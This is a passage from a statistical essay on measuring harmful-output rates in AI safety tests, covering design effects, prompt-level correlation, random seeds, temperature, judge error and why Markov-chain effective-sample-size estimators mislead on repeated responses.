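Var(ȳ) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [(1 − ρ) + mρ] = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This is the variance of ȳ as an estimate of the prompt-population rate, and the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Bottomley and colleagues give the same expression but mistakenly describe its group-size term as the number of groups.

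If the target is instead the fixed-prompt rate, only the responses are random, so the design effect is 1 − ρ, with ρ now calculated from the spread of pᵢ among the test's own prompts. This result requires the same number of repeats for every prompt. If the numbers differ, testers should calculate the harmful share for each prompt and then average those shares, because pooling all the responses would give more weight to prompts with more repeats.

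The design effect can be below 1 even though the responses are independent once the prompts are fixed, because it compares the test with n independent observations that each use one of the test's prompts picked at random. Such a sample could include too many weak prompts by chance. Sending every prompt exactly 25 times removes this source of error, just as fixing the number of prompts about weapons and fraud does. The formula for n_eff based on pairwise correlations does not account for this gain because it assumes that all scores have the same variance.

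For the 200-prompt test with an observed rate of 2% and ρ = 0.3, the two targets give very different results:

| Target | Design effect | n_eff | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-prompt rate | 0.7 | about 7,100 | 0.17 points | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Prompt-population rate | 8.2 | about 610 | 0.57 points | 0.9% to 3.1% |

The formula for independent responses gives a standard error of 0.20 points, which is slightly too large for the harmful-output rate on a fixed set of prompts and much too small for the rate across the population of prompts.

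The population with 6.4% weak prompts shows where the difference comes from. A test of 200 prompts would include about 13 weak ones, which together receive 325 responses and produce about 100 harmful ones. If the testers send the same prompts again, the number of harmful responses has a standard deviation of about 8. If they draw 200 new prompts, the number of weak prompts also varies, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and each weak prompt adds about eight harmful responses. This raises the standard deviation of the number of harmful responses to about 28.

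Rerunning a test on the same prompts therefore measures only the smaller of the two errors, the variation between responses, which Wang calls prediction noise. It doesn't measure the variation from the choice of prompts, which he calls data noise. He criticizes Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 computer tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

Comparing the totals of whole runs is also a poor way to measure prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of a test with 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. He estimated the variance of the test average both from the five run averages and from the variation among the five answers to each question. The estimates from the run averages had about 500 times the variance of the others. The spread of only five averages depends largely on chance, whereas the other method combines information from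 all 100 questions.

### Choosing the target

The responses alone do not show which standard error is right. Economists face the same choice when their data come in groups, such as workers in different states. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that many economists choose wrongly by adjusting for groups whenever the adjustment changes the result. They recommend asking instead how the researchers collected the data, and in particular whether the population of interest includes groups missing from the sample.

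Their example is a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 groups. A treatment lowers the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and raises it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. From a random sample of about 100,000 people, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.004 without the adjustment for groups and 0.100 with it. The smaller standard error is correct because all 100 groups are in the sample, so a new sample would contain the same groups. If the 100 groups were a small sample from thousands, the estimate would also depend on which groups were included, and the adjustment would be necessary.

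In a safety test, each prompt is a group. If we only want to know about the 200 prompts, every group is in the sample and 1 − ρ applies. If we also want to know about other prompts, most groups are missing from the sample and 1 + (m − 1)ρ applies.

NIST's guidance AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), is built on this distinction. It calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If we count harmful responses instead of correct answers, these are the fixed-prompt rate and the prompt-population rate. The guidance leaves the choice to the evaluator, who should state which one an interval describes.

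The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy can change the conclusion of a comparison. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance, compares language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. A common formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Intervals based on it are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the spread of the scores includes the differences between questions.

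NIST also shows that tests with the same average score can have different correlations. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are valid. The models' results on the table problems were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. This makes ρ higher for the table problems, so repeating one adds less information about similar problems.

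These comparisons come from generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution. They can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, but they need more assumptions. Some programs that fit them also report an intraclass correlation. According to *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, this number measures correlation on an unobserved continuous scale behind the yes-or-no outcomes and should not go directly into a design effect. For rare outcomes, it is much larger than the correlation between the actual labels. If prompt difficulties follow a normal distribution on that scale and the harmful-output rate is 2%, a reported value of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04 between the labels.

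Psychologists call it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy when researchers use the narrower target to support a broader claim. Clark described the fallacy in 1973. Researchers commit it when they test people on a few words or sentences, ignore the differences between those items, and draw conclusions about language in general.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found the same problem in GSM-Symbolic, a well-known benchmark study. GSM-Symbolic made 50 versions of each of 100 school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the study concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning abilities. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole problems along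 with all their versions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have done somewhat worse, but 100 problems were too few to establish it.

### Hand-picked prompts

An interval for the prompt-population rate assumes that the testers drew their prompts at random from that population, which is rarely true. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at major conferences. In 43.3% of them, the authors wrote at least some items by hand, and 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Miller describes his population of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

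Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, reject this kind of reasoning. They write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". One of their examples is a survey of women in a shelter for victims of domestic abuse. A researcher can describe the current residents without a standard error. To say anything about other women, the researcher has to assume that the residents are like a random sample of some larger group. But shelters differ in whom they admit, and the staff's experience with earlier residents affects later admissions.

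Dependence of this kind can greatly increase the true standard error. Berk and Freedman imagine a probation officer who has a 50% chance of citing a person for a violation if he cited the previous person, and a 10% chance otherwise. If 17 of 100 people receive citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, while the correct one is 5.8. The autocorrelation time, τ, gives nearly the same answer. Neighbouring cases have a correlation of 0.4, so τ is 1.4/0.6, or 2.33, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2.33, or 1.53.

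In a second version, the officer compares each person with one of the previous four, chosen at random. The correct standard error rises to 6.2 points, but the correlation between neighbouring cases falls to about 0.12, which is easy to miss. Someone writing prompts to break a model's safeguards may similarly return to ideas that have recently worked.

This objection does not apply to the fixed-prompt interval, because the model generates its responses at random and the testers can run it again on the same prompts. A cautious tester could therefore report only that the rate for these 200 prompts is between 1.7% and 2.3%.

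But few readers care only about those 200 prompts. Applying the same interval to similar prompts assumes that a different set of 200 would have exactly the same average rate. That is harder to believe than random sampling, because it leaves out the differences between prompts. The population model's assumption is explicit, so critics can say why the prompts are not like a random sample. I would report the wider interval for any claim about similar prompts, and describe it as the uncertainty that random sampling would produce.

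The wider interval is still too narrow if many of the prompts are variations on a few ideas, and it may be too wide if the prompts were deliberately spread across topics, which is a form of stratification.

Testers can also make the assumption true by collecting a real population of prompts, say 1,000, and drawing 200 of them at random. Because the test then covers a fifth of the population, the variance from the choice of prompts falls by a fifth, and the standard error in the running example falls from 0.57 to 0.51 points. The resulting confidence interval is valid for the 1,000 prompts, however the testers found them, but not for other prompts.

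### What a deployment claim needs

The fixed-prompt rate is the right target when the specific prompts matter, such as when a developer wants to know whether an update has changed a model's responses to 200 known attacks. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to get those particular questions right.

A claim about deployment concerns prompts that users have not sent yet, so it needs a prompt-population rate. The population should be the prompts that people will send, each weighted by how often they send it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying the population before the test, along with what counts as a harmful response and what resources an attacker has.

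Neither standard error accounts for differences between the test's prompts and real use. Suppose the 2% rate is exactly right for the population the test prompts were drawn from, but only one in 1,000 real requests resembles those prompts and the rest never get a harmful response. The rate in everyday use is then 0.002%. An attacker who has found one of the weak prompts and keeps sending it gets a harmful response 31% of the time.

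Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. One is a harmless question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any attempt to trick them, but these figures partly measure how often they answer harmless questions.

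The rewritten maths problems in GSM-Symbolic contained larger numbers than the originals, although the paper had said otherwise. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight remaining models.

Testers can correct part of the mismatch by weighting the results by how common each type of prompt is in real use, if they know this. But they can't use weighting to estimate a rate for types of prompt that the test left out.

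## Do random seeds, temperature or the grader add correlation?

Repeats of a fixed prompt are independent unless something links their labels, such as the judge or the random numbers used to generate the responses. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, instead changes each prompt's probability of a harmful response, pᵢ, and therefore the intraclass correlation ρ.

### How a seed produces a response

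A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one using numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. The random seed is an integer that sets the generator's starting state, so the same seed always gives the same numbers.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) describes the sampler in vLLM, a program for running open models. For each possible next token, the sampler draws a random number from an exponential distribution and divides the token's probability by that number. It then picks the token with the largest result. Suppose the first token of a response is "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with probability 0.8 or "Sure" with probability 0.2. If the random numbers are 1.6 and 0.3, the results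 are 0.5 and 0.67, so the response begins with "Sure". Over many draws, the sampler picks "Sure" 20% of the time.

Taking logarithms turns this rule into the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Because this noise is separate from the model's probabilities, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) can record the noise used to generate a text, change the model's input, and replay the same noise to see how the text would have differed.

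Testers often use consecutive seeds, such as 42 and 43, but with a sound generator these don't give similar random numbers. On Nvidia graphics processors, PyTorch's *Generator* uses the Philox algorithm, which produces each number by scrambling a counter together with a key. NumPy's *Philox counter-based RNG* describes another version, which hashes the seed to derive the key and gives independent sequences for different keys. According to NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation*, the hashing turns even low-quality seeds into good starting states with very high probability.

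Older generators were less reliable. *Design Flaws in the Implementation of the Ziggurat and Monty Python methods* shows that Matlab's randn function could give correlated sequences from different seeds because it filled its starting state using a simple linear rule. An older page of the PyTorch documentation recommended large seeds with a good balance of 0 and 1 bits, whereas the current page allows any 32-bit integer. On current software, seeds 42 to 66 should give 25 practically independent responses to a prompt.

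### Reused seeds

Using a seed twice on the same prompt is a more serious mistake, because the second response may be a copy of the first. *Long run or broken software?* (Cook, 2016) describes developers who split a large simulation into many processes and assigned their seeds at random, which made it almost certain that some processes shared a seed. Two processes with the same seed give identical results, and anyone who counts both will underestimate the variation.

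Suppose the testers in the 200-prompt test use only five seeds, each five times per prompt. If reusing a seed always returns the same response to a prompt, the 5,000 responses contain just 1,000 different draws. With ρ = 0.3, the standard error of the fixed-prompt rate rises from 0.17 to 0.37 percentage points. The effective sample size for the prompt-population rate falls only from about 610 to 455, because most of the uncertainty in that rate comes from the choice of prompts.

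Two repeats of the same prompt will rarely share a seed if seeds are chosen at random from a large enough range. The test has 60,000 pairs of repeats that share a prompt. With 65,536 possible seeds, about one of those pairs would also share a seed, and with four billion, almost certainly none would. Consecutive seeds never repeat, so they are safer.

Using one seed for many different prompts can also create correlation. Ali tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times each. All the questions in a pass shared one seed, and each pass used a new seed. A random number that favoured the letter B in one question then favoured B in the others too. The share of answers going to each letter varied between passes about 12 times as much as it would by chance.

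Ali tested for such links by calculating the correlations between questions across the 100 passes and taking the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A large eigenvalue means that a group of questions tends to be right or wrong in the same passes. For the 41 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, noise alone should produce eigenvalues up to about 2.69, but the largest was 10.0. In 12 runs with a separate seed for every answer, covering several models and benchmarks, no eigenvalue exceeded its noise limit. These null results are stronger evidence against weak correlation spread over many questions than against correlation within a small cluster. In Ali's simulations, the test missed a cluster of nine linked questions at least three quarters of the time.

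The effect of the shared seed was not visible in the total number of correct answers. The variance of that total between passes was 0.83 times what independent answers would give. Correct answers were spread over all four letters, so a pass with more B answers did better on some questions and worse on others.

A safety test may not have this protection. Refusals to very different requests often begin with the same words, so a random number that makes "Sure" more likely than "I" could push many borderline prompts towards a harmful response at once. In the 200-prompt test, with its 13 or so weak prompts, the number of harmful responses has a standard deviation of about 8 if the seeds are independent. This would rise to about 12 if the weak prompts had a correlation of 0.1 within a pass, and to about 30 if a shared seed made them all fail or refuse together in each pass. Ali didn't study refusals,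 so the size of this effect in safety tests is unknown, but testers can easily avoid it by numbering the responses from 1 to 5,000 and using each number as the seed.

Plesser and Jahnsen (2010), in *Re-seeding invalidates tests of random number generators*, found the same error in a test of random number generators that simulates a gambler who plays until ruin. The test's designers had concluded that several respected generators were defective, but they had restarted the generator with the same seed for each starting point of the game, so results they treated as independent were correlated.

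Anything else that the questions in a pass share can have the same effect. Ali also gave all questions in a pass the same five worked examples and changed the examples between passes. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers, and this time the number of correct answers had 1.51 times the expected variance. A safety test that picks a new system prompt for each pass and applies it to every request has the same structure.

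### Shared noise on purpose

Sharing random numbers can be useful for comparing two models. Simulation researchers call this the method of common random numbers, which *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall. Like giving both models the same prompts, it helps because noise that raises or lowers both scores together partly cancels in the difference.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models by giving both models the same prompt and seed. Sharing the seed changes how their responses are paired, but not each model's own distribution of responses or the expected difference between their scores.

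Sampling two models with the same seed can make the comparison between them more precise. Suppose the models choose between a refusal token and a harmful one, and on some prompt they pick the harmful token 2% and 3% of the time. With separate seeds, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.0487. With a shared seed, the second model gives a harmful response whenever the first does, so they differ only 1% of the time and the variance is 0.0099. Testers then need about a fifth as many responses for the same precision. The gain is smaller for longer responses, because after the first different token the models are continuing different texts.

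Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions. When the models shared seeds, the comparison was equally accurate with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for very similar models, such as compressed versions of one original, and practically zero for very different ones. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how quickly the benefit disappears as models diverge, by comparing a small model with slightly altered copies of itself on school maths problems. With shared seeds, the correlation between their scores was 0.88 for the smallest change, 0.56 for a change three times as large, and 0.28 for one ten times as large. With independent seeds, it was close to zero throughout.

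Shared seeds change the results when a judge picks the better of two responses. If two models give the preferred answer 40% and 50% of the time, the weaker one wins 20% of comparisons with independent seeds and none with shared seeds. It trails by 10 points either way, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing seeds can change how three or more models rank by average win rate.

Comparisons between models can therefore share seeds, provided that each repeat of each prompt has its own seed. But if two laboratories both test the same model with seed 42, their results may agree partly because they used the same random numbers, so the second test is not a fully independent replication.

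### Temperature

The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. In the earlier example, the chance of starting with "Sure" is 20% at T = 1, 5.9% at T = 0.5 and 0.1% at T = 0.2. At T = 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Repeats at a temperature near zero are nearly identical. Each pᵢ moves towards 0 or 1, ρ approaches 1, and n_eff for the prompt-population rate falls towards the number of prompts. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At T = 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. At T = 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. The variance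 within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so ρ is 1. With 200 questions and 25 repeats of each, n_eff would fall from about 556 to 200.

Lowering the temperature can also change the rate itself. If the probabilities in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score rises from 2/3 at T = 1 to 3/4 at T = 0. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce variance. For rare harmful outputs the bias could be much worse. If each response in the 200-prompt test depended on one choice between two tokens, greedy decoding would reduce each weak prompt's 31.4% chance of a harmful response to zero, and the measured rate would be zero for a model that gives harmful responses 2% of the time at T = 1.

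Real responses depend on many tokens, and the measured effect of temperature varies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found failure rates of about 5.5% at T = 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1 in repeated tests of a small Gemma model. Some of the increase may be incoherent text, since its companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), counts gibberish as a failure.

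Broadwater's main comparison uses 100 repeats per prompt at T = 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, because rare failures take more repeats to appear at low temperatures. This allocation is reasonable for finding occasional failures on particular prompts, but the opposite allocation would be better for estimating the rate across the prompt population, because each repeat adds the least information at low temperatures.

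### Why labels flip at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, whatever the seed. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how far this holds for refusals, using 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds (42 to 46) at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five labels were not all the same.

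| Model | Labels flip at T = 0 | Labels flip at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

These percentages allow a rough estimate of ρ, although they are not correlations themselves and would rise with more repeats, since each prompt's label would have more chances to change. Larsen also reports the average share of a prompt's five labels that match the most common one. For Llama, this is 98.5% at T = 0 and 92.6% at T = 1, so two responses to the same prompt got different labels at most about 3% of the time at T = 0 and 14% at T = 1. Llama refused 79% of requests on average. If that share was similar at both temperatures, ρ for refusing or not refusing was at least about 0.9 at T = 0 and 0.6 at T = 1. Five repeats of a prompt would then be worth at most about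 1.1 independent responses at T = 0 and 1.5 at T = 1 for estimating the prompt-population rate.

The flips at T = 0 can't come from the sampler's random numbers, because greedy decoding doesn't use them. Larsen thinks hardware is a likely cause. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles different batches of requests, and rounding then changes the last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response follows from the new token. All five greedy responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5.

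Some flips came from the judge alone. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 flips, but prompts with identical responses may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels for only one of 643 such prompts. Larsen could not make this check for the other two models. He left the judge's temperature at the default of 1, which probably contributed to its inconsistency.

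Hardware noise of this kind makes repeats less alike, which lowers ρ slightly. Other server conditions could raise ρ. Broadwater treats repeats as independent but warns that temporary server effects or rate limits might correlate them, which would make the intervals too narrow.

### The judge as a source of dependence

A judge that makes random mistakes, independently for each response, also lowers the correlation between labels, but consistent mistakes can raise it. If the judge never flags harmful advice written as fiction, it will give all 25 responses to a prompt that asks for a story the same "harmless" label.

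Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how consistent such mistakes are. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with the correct one. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three versions of the instructions, for 52,500 judgments in total. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately among correct and incorrect answers, so the difference between the two groups could not inflate it.

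On the 150 items with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and instructions. Ten ratings of one item were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Under the standard instructions, even unlimited ratings from the model with the least correlated ratings would be worth at most 1.99 independent ratings, the 1/ρ ceiling. Larger models' ratings were not noticeably less correlated than those of smaller models.

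The correlation of 0.50 to 0.93 is between several ratings of the same response. The ρ in the design effect for a harmful-output rate is the correlation between the labels of different responses to the same prompt, so these values should not be used in that formula. A tester who grades each of 5,000 responses ten times has 50,000 ratings but still only 5,000 responses. Zhang and Martinez also caution that their figures come from one family of benchmarks and may not carry over to other tasks, and judging harm is quite different from checking answers.

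Their simulations show why repeated grading doesn't remove a shared error. In the simulations, 30% of items were positive, and the judge accepted 15% of negative items and rejected 10% of positive ones. When the errors were independent, a single rating per item overestimated the positive share by about 7 percentage points, while a majority vote of ten ratings was almost exactly right. When ratings of the same item had a correlation of 0.9, both methods overestimated the share by 8 points. More ratings give a better estimate of the label the judge tends to give an item, but that label may not be the correct one.

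A judge's agreement with itself can easily be mistaken for accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that assumes independent ratings and estimates error rates without the true labels. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings they tried. They also fitted a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance. On the balanced items, its intervals were about twelve times as wide and contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings. On a harder set, they contained it in only 12 of 21.

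A second judge can reveal errors that rerunning the first would miss. Larsen had both Claude and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 responses from two of his models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them, but Llama labeled 5.6% as full compliance and Claude labeled 8.3%. If the responses were independent, the standard error of either figure would be about 0.15 percentage points or less, so the choice of judge mattered far more than random variation between responses.

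Human labels for a sample of the responses are a better check than comparing two judges, because a disagreement does not show which judge is right and both judges can make the same mistake. In the 35 settings where the judge accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, Zhang and Martinez found that adding human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose the labeled items to match the true proportions of correct and incorrect answers, so a simple random sample would have helped somewhat less.

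## Does the Markov chain correction work on repeated outputs?

The formula works on repeated outputs, but most of the estimators do not. The variance of any average depends on the sum of all pairwise correlations, whether the data come from a Markov chain or from repeated prompts. Programs for Markov chains estimate that sum by adding the correlations at successive lags until they can't be distinguished from noise. Repeated responses to a prompt have no natural order, so the estimate depends on the order in which the testers saved them.

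In the 200-prompt test with ρ = 0.3, the correct n_eff for the prompt-population rate is about 610. A standard program should give roughly that number if the file keeps the 25 responses to each prompt together. If someone shuffles the file, the same program gives about 5,000.

### Order, stationarity and decay

The lag-based method suits data such as economic growth, where one quarter's conditions carry over into the next. *The World's Simplest Ergodic Theorem* (2010) applies it to 252 quarters (63 years) of US growth figures. The correlations extend about ten quarters in either direction, so the 252 quarters are equivalent to only 11 or 12 independent observations.

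Repeated responses to a prompt are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. According to *Exchangeable Processes*, a stationary sequence is exchangeable exactly when predictions from it depend only on how often each outcome has occurred. If three of a prompt's first ten responses were harmful, the chance that the eleventh is harmful is the same whether those three came first or last. In a Markov chain, by contrast, predictions depend only on the current value.

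Repeats of a single prompt do satisfy the second assumption, stationarity. If reordering the responses doesn't change their joint distribution, then starting the sequence a few responses later doesn't change it either.

The third assumption, that correlations shrink as responses get further apart, fails. All repeats of a randomly drawn prompt share its pᵢ, so the first response has a correlation of 0.3 with both the second and the 25th. After a harmful response, another response to the same prompt has a 31.4% probability of being harmful, whether it comes next or 20 repeats later. In a two-state Markov chain with the same rate and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours, this probability would be 31.4% after one step, 10.8% after two and 2.2% after five. Putting 0.3 into the AR(1) formula gives τ = 1.86 and n_eff = 2,692, and this n_eff is more than four times too high.

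The average over repeats of one prompt does not converge on the population rate, because the correlation between repeats does not decay. *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* (2022) proves that an average converges on its expected value if the sum of all covariances grows more slowly than n². The theorem doesn't require stationarity, but most of the covariances have to shrink towards zero. For repeats of one prompt, they stay constant, so the sum grows like n². The extreme case is a sequence of identical copies, which *The World's Simplest Ergodic Theorem* compares to checking a news story against a second copy of the same newspaper.

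Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent sequences. Here, a prompt and its pᵢ are drawn at random, and the responses are then independent given that prompt. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* notes that this is a special case of the theorem that stationary processes are mixtures of ergodic ones. One long run of an ergodic process is enough to find the overall average. Repeats are stationary but not ergodic, so a long run of them gives only the average for one prompt.

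Repeated responses to one prompt are like a Markov chain that can never leave its starting prompt. Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC* uses the term pseudo-convergence for a chain that seems to have converged but has covered only part of its target. An estimator applied to one prompt's 25 responses would give autocorrelations near zero and an n_eff near 25, but for the prompt-population rate, those responses carry only about as much information as three independent ones.

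Treating the 200 prompts as 200 separate chains at least reveals the problem. Stan's R̂ would be about √(1/0.7), or 1.2, far above the recommended limit of 1.01. Running the chains longer, the usual remedy, would not help, because each prompt has its own rate and the chains' averages would settle at different values.

If the target is the fixed-prompt rate, there is almost nothing to correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compared five runs of a small Llama model, each with 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. The success rate on a given problem varied between runs only slightly more than it would if attempts were independent, implying a correlation of about 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). That correlation would raise the variance by less than 2% with 25 repeats, but by 18% with 256.

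### Where the two formulas agree

Suppose the file is in prompt order, with m responses to each of J prompts. Two responses have correlation ρ if they belong to the same prompt and zero otherwise. At a lag k smaller than m, each prompt contains m − k pairs, so the whole file contains J(m − k) correlated pairs. Dividing by n = Jm, the same divisor as in the usual autocovariance estimate, gives the autocorrelation averaged over file positions:

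ρ̄ₖ = ρ × J(m − k)/(Jm) = ρ(1 − k/m)

The autocorrelation is zero from lag m onward. In the 200-prompt test, it falls linearly from 0.288 at lag 1 to 0.012 at lag 24.

To get the autocorrelation time, we add these values for k from 1 to m − 1. The sum of 1 − k/m over those lags is (m − 1) − (m − 1)/2, or (m − 1)/2. Therefore

τ = 1 + 2 Σₖ ρ̄ₖ = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is exactly the design effect, 8.2 in the example, so n/τ and n divided by the design effect are the same number.

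The result does not require n to be large, because dividing by n instead of n − k already includes the factor 1 − k/n from the exact variance formula.

Dufour (1998), in *Estimation of the mean and autocorrelations of a stationary process*, gives the exact formula for stationary sequences, but a file in prompt order isn't stationary. The 24th and 25th responses have a correlation of 0.3, while the 25th and 26th are uncorrelated because they belong to different prompts. Averaging the correlations over positions solves this problem, because the variance depends only on their total. Bay and Yearick similarly note that the design effect holds for any pattern of correlations if ρ is the average over all pairs and every response has the same expected value.

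### Shuffling the file

Randomly shuffling the 5,000 labels leaves the observed share at 2% and its true variance unchanged, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its numbers.

What changes is where the correlation appears. Any two positions in the shuffled file hold responses to the same prompt with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1) = 24/4,999, or about 0.5%. The correlation between them is therefore 0.3 × 24/4,999, or about 0.0014, at every lag from 1 to 4,999. With the weights 1 − k/n, these values still add up to the correct total:

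1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) × 0.00144 = 1 + 4,999 × 0.00144 = 8.2

Such a small correlation matters only because so many pairs share it. In an example from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of votes raises the number of votes needed from 1,051 to 1,174, and at 0.001, no number of votes is enough.

With 5,000 responses, a sample autocorrelation has a standard error of about 1/√5,000, or 0.014. This is ten times the autocorrelation we are looking for, so the estimators can't reliably detect it.

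The 0.0014 does not even show up on average. Dufour and Roy (1985), in *Some Robust Exact Results on Sample Autocorrelations and Tests of Randomness*, show that for exchangeable data the expected sample autocorrelation at lag k is

E[ρ̂ₖ] = −(n − k)/[n(n − 1)]

provided the values are not all equal. The true correlation does not appear in this formula. At lag 1 the result is −1/n, or −0.0002 for the shuffled file, whether ρ is 0, 0.3 or 0.99.

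Subtracting the sample average, ȳ, removes the correlation. If a test happens to include too many weak prompts, ȳ is above p, and this shared error produces the 0.0014. Sample autocorrelations are calculated from deviations from ȳ because p is unknown, so the shared error cancels.

When 100 harmful labels are scattered at random over 5,000 positions, we expect about two adjacent pairs of harmful labels. If there are exactly two, the sample autocorrelation at lag 1 is practically zero. About six times in ten, the next two autocorrelations sum to zero or less, so a program using Geyer's rule stops there and reports an n_eff of 5,000. If it stopped at the same point with no adjacent pairs, it would report about 5,210, and with five pairs, about 4,710. Sokal's window would stop after about five lags and also give roughly 5,000, with a standard error of about 300.

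Once the responses are shuffled, no estimator can determine from the labels alone how the harmful responses are grouped by prompt. Suppose two tests each produce 100 harmful and 4,900 harmless responses, but the harmful ones come from four prompts in the first test and from 100 different prompts in the second. After shuffling, every arrangement of the labels is equally likely in both tests, even though the first test is far less precise for the prompt-population rate. Distinguishing the two tests requires knowing which prompt each response belongs to.

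Many testers save responses in an order that has much the same effect as shuffling the file. A script may run through all 200 prompts in order 25 times, so that responses to the same prompt are 200 lines apart. The correlation is then 0.3 at lags 200, 400 and so on up to 4,800, and zero in between. Weighted by 1 − k/n, these 24 values again give τ = 8.2. A plot of the autocorrelations that extends to lag 200 would show a clear spike there, but Geyer's rule and Sokal's window would almost always stop long before that lag and give an n_eff near 5,000. Scripts that send many requests at once and save each response when it arrives can scatter the repeats less regularly.

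### More repeats and longer chains

A Markov chain that mixes well keeps adding information as it runs, because its later values depend less and less on where it started. Twice as many draws give twice the n_eff. More repeats of the same prompts give

n_eff = Jm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

which approaches J/ρ as m grows. For 200 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the limit is about 667. The table compares this with a chain whose τ is 8.2.

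| Responses | Repeats per prompt | n_eff for 200 prompts | n_eff for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 610 | 610 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 637 | 1,220 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 651 | 2,439 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 665 | 24,390 |

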